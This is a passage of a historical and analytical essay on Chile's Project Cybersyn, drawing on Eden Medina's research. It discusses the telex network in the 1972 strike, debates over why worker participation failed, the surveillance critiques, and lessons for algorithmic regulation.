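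This puts Medina between two positions in an older debate, both of which she cites in a 2012 reply to commentators on her book. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers. Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that buses were banned from the parkways anyway and that there were other routes, so the rules mattered more than the bridges' design. In Cybersyn, both the design and the rules mattered, but the rules were much easier to change.

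### Taking the tools without the politics

Beer considered cybernetics a neutral science and recognised that his tools could make capitalists richer or strengthen a fascist government. Medina reports, on Beer's word, that in 1973 members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to praise the design while rejecting its emphasis on worker participation. That year the governments of Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and South Africa, under apartheid, invited him to build similar systems. Beer complained that this put him in a false position.

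People in Chile also took an interest in individual parts of Project Cybersyn. General Carlos Prats, who headed the armed forces, saw military uses for the operations room. Cañete, the interpreter, recalled that owners of private factories asked to join the project because they would get a free telex machine. The team sometimes offered the free machines to win over managers in state plants too.

The invitations show only that two repressive governments expected such a system to be useful, since neither built one with Beer. But they could have dropped worker participation without changing the software. Cyberstride compared a number with a range, and it ran the same way whether a mechanic or a manager had supplied them. Workers' role in providing knowledge existed only in the procedure for building the models. The recovery time was part of the system itself, but a government that wanted to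 intervene at once could set it to zero.

In his April 1973 paper "On Decybernation", Beer warned of "instruments of oppression". He worried about people taking the invention apart, so he wanted Chile to adopt it whole. Medina argues, more pessimistically, that even a complete system could serve other ends under different rulers, and that only the government could decide to keep it whole.

In March 1972 Beer proposed another plan, Project Cyberfolk, which would put meters in a representative sample of homes so that people could signal approval or disapproval of political speeches on television. Citizens would contribute their reactions without controlling anything, and Beer believed that the government would respond to them instead of repressing opposing views. But he said little about how the signals would travel. The same meters could produce pooled readings, which would show a president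 that a speech had gone badly, or readings that officials could trace to each household, which would give a dictator a list of opponents.

### The telex network in the October strike

The telex network was the only component the Allende government used regularly, and it had the least politics in its design. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, where members of the Cybersyn team and senior officials monitored telex messages from across the country. Beer remembered the noise of twenty machines running at once and, according to Medina, estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned which roads were open and which places most needed fuel or raw materials, and sent trucks accordingly.

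Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The truck owners' association also had 40,000 members, so that figure may not be a count of the drivers who stopped work. The small number of loyal trucks helps explain why the telexes were useful. Dispatchers could direct the trucks one by one, and a message about a blocked road could save a large part of the day's deliveries.

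Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet, a concession that probably also helped end the strike. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government used the telexes in the same way, but the telexes could not stop attacks on the vehicles still running. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina describes the telexes as linking the government's vertical command to what was happening on factory floors. Officials and project staff were at the centre of this network, and factory managers ordinarily sent in the data. Workers mattered to the outcome and may have supplied some of the information in the messages, but that is different from using the network themselves or deciding where the trucks went. Popular retellings sometimes overstate their role by suggesting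 that they ran the network.

The strike network also lacked the normal ranges and recovery times that were supposed to protect factories, because in an emergency officials wanted to hear everything immediately. Allende's officials used the telexes for central command, although Beer's team had planned to use them for decentralised management.

Members of the project drew different conclusions from this success. Schwember wrote a few weeks later that the team's real power had grown beyond its wildest fantasies. CORFO set up a computing directorate to connect more plants. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to much more of Chilean life and to give workers control of Cybersyn, which would have been the largest political change in the project. Meanwhile Flores, the project's most powerful supporter, became economy minister and turned to inflation, hoarding and the threat of a coup, problems he decided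 technology could do little about. By February 1973 Beer was complaining that his relationship with Flores had almost completely collapsed.

### Three explanations of why participation failed

In "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason" (1981), Werner Ulrich blamed Cybersyn's design. In Medina's summary, he argued that the system limited the idea of worker participation, benefited the state more than the workers, and equated important information with what computers could identify. The absence index, which left out workers' reasons for staying away, fits the last point. If Ulrich was right, a finished Cybersyn would have changed little for workers even without the coup, because training would have taught them to read the figures but the state would still have decided what the figures were for.

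In *Cybersyn desde la “escuela berlinesa” de estudios y teorías de medios*, Diego Gómez-Venegas gives the machines even more weight. He praises Medina's research but objects that studies like hers treat technology as something people create and then operate, and so miss how machines themselves organise knowledge and power. This usefully extends Ulrich's point, since a mainframe that takes one set of numbers a day limits what anyone, including a workers' committee, can report through it. But it does not explain why Kohn asked the managers for those numbers and never the workers.

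Beer thought the design was sound but that Chile had adopted only pieces of it. The system needed new relationships between workers, managers, engineers and civil servants, but most people saw it as a set of gadgets. If there had been no coup and the project had continued in the same way, Beer would have expected it to make Chile's old management more efficient, unless the government trained workers and reorganised the factories. Espejo, who put the practical models first, would have expected the reorganisation to follow once the models had proved useful.

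Events after the October strike count against Espejo's view. The telex network had clearly proved its worth, and CORFO responded by connecting more factories without giving workers more say in them. The case of MADEMSA, where the system depended on one interventor, supports Beer's emphasis on organisation.

Medina attributes the limits of Cybersyn's political design to several causes. The designers had a limited picture of who would hold power, engineers treated workers much as Chilean society already did, and the economic crisis pushed the government towards keeping order instead of changing factories. She also points out that, to work as intended, the system needed the same changes in Chilean society that Beer hoped it would help bring about. The engineers were also trying to model an economy that kept changing, and they used production figures when inflation, shortages and strikes mattered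 more.

Medina's account implies that a few calmer years would have only partly helped worker participation. The training programmes might have started, but engineers would have kept consulting managers, as they had before the strike, unless someone gave them a reason to stop.

Medina's explanation fits the most evidence, but it is the hardest to disprove because she does not say how much each cause mattered. Ulrich's explanation better accounts for the interventor's sole right to the first alert, which came from the plan and not from the engineers' conduct in the factories. But Beer wanted workers to help set the ranges, which allowed them more influence than Ulrich's criticism suggests. A fair test would have required several years at a plant where workers chose the indices and set the ranges under a manager who supported them. Beer would have expected these workers to gain real control,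 while Ulrich would have expected them to become better informed about decisions that the state still made.

### The charge of surveillance

Critics at the time were more worried about the state's power over everyone. In January 1973 the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* ran an article about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told readers that Popular Unity was controlling them by computer. In Britain, a *New Scientist* editorial that February said Beer would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history" if the project succeeded. The British magazine *Science for People* also attacked the system as too centralised.

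Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised Chile's previous government, wrote to *New Scientist* that he did not believe Stafford Beer's team could have got such a large new model working in a few months with Chile's equipment. He found the whole idea monstrous and was glad it was not yet real.

Medina replies that the charge of authoritarian control was overstated because Cybersyn could do so little. She attributes the charge partly to Cold War fears and the Chilean right's wider campaign against Allende. Some critics had misunderstood the design, and at least one on the British left disliked the contrast between Beer's socialist client and his comfortable life as a consultant. She also defends the system by pointing to the recovery times and the small number of indices, though the recovery times may not have worked in practice.

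Medina is right about the system of 1973, because a few daily figures on cotton and worker absence could not have supported a police state. The critics' motives are worth knowing, but they do not show that the critics were wrong about where such a system could lead. Medina herself says in her book that changed relationships could turn Cybersyn towards totalitarianism, and much of the protection against this came from a shortage of computing power, which was bound to ease. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces a diagram adapted from Beer's *Platform for Change* (1975) and remarks that it seems, inadvertently, to anticipate digital surveillance.

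### From Cybersyn to algorithmic regulation

Medina drew lessons for present-day government in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*. The term "algorithmic regulation" comes from the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who described it in 2013 as a four-step method. Policymakers decide what outcome they want, measure in real time whether they are getting it, use algorithms to adjust what the government does, and periodically check that the algorithms are working.

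Medina presents Cybersyn as an early example of algorithmic regulation. The government wanted to raise production, collected figures daily, and used software called Cyberstride to detect trouble, but the coup came before anyone could do much to evaluate the algorithms. The software fits the example only loosely, since it raised the alarm and people decided what to do.

Medina argues that transparency is not enough without democratic control. Her example is software that some American courts use in sentencing, which the legal scholar Sonja Starr has criticised. It estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend from facts such as gender, education and place of residence, and companies often keep the method secret. Publishing the formula would show defendants that living in a city raised their score, but it would not change the score. In O'Reilly's terms, transparency opens the third step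 to scrutiny, while democratic control also requires a say in choosing the goal and judging the results. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which draws on Medina's history, similarly argues that a computer's ability to work out an economic plan does not settle who controls the system.

On privacy, Medina argues that governments and companies should ask what data they need, now that collecting everything is easy. She cites a review group set up by President Obama, which recommended that telephone companies keep call records and that the government get a court order for specific ones. Cybersyn's recovery times also made the centre wait, but no independent body enforced them, whereas a court is separate from the agency that wants the records.

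Medina proposes that algorithms should work more like law, reversing O'Reilly's suggestion that algorithms could be a model for improving law. She means that the public should pay attention to how officials develop and adopt algorithms, and that organisations should oversee the collection and use of data to protect civil rights. This is urgent because technical infrastructure lasts and becomes hard to change once people depend on it.

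Medina put the constructive lessons first and left "a more critical analysis for subsequent work". Gender bias and the system's distance from Chile's political problems appear only briefly in the conclusion. This makes the essay more hopeful than her historical research. For instance, her lesson that the state can encourage technology that benefits workers relies heavily on Beer's proposal for worker control, which the government never put into practice.

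The Chilean case shows the limits of the comparison with law. Allende's government took over factories under a 1932 decree that the intervening governments had not repealed. Laws can therefore outlast the politics that produced them and serve a later government's purposes, much as a computer system can. Courts and elections let people challenge such uses, but on 11 September 1973 the military overthrew the elected government and ended the project.
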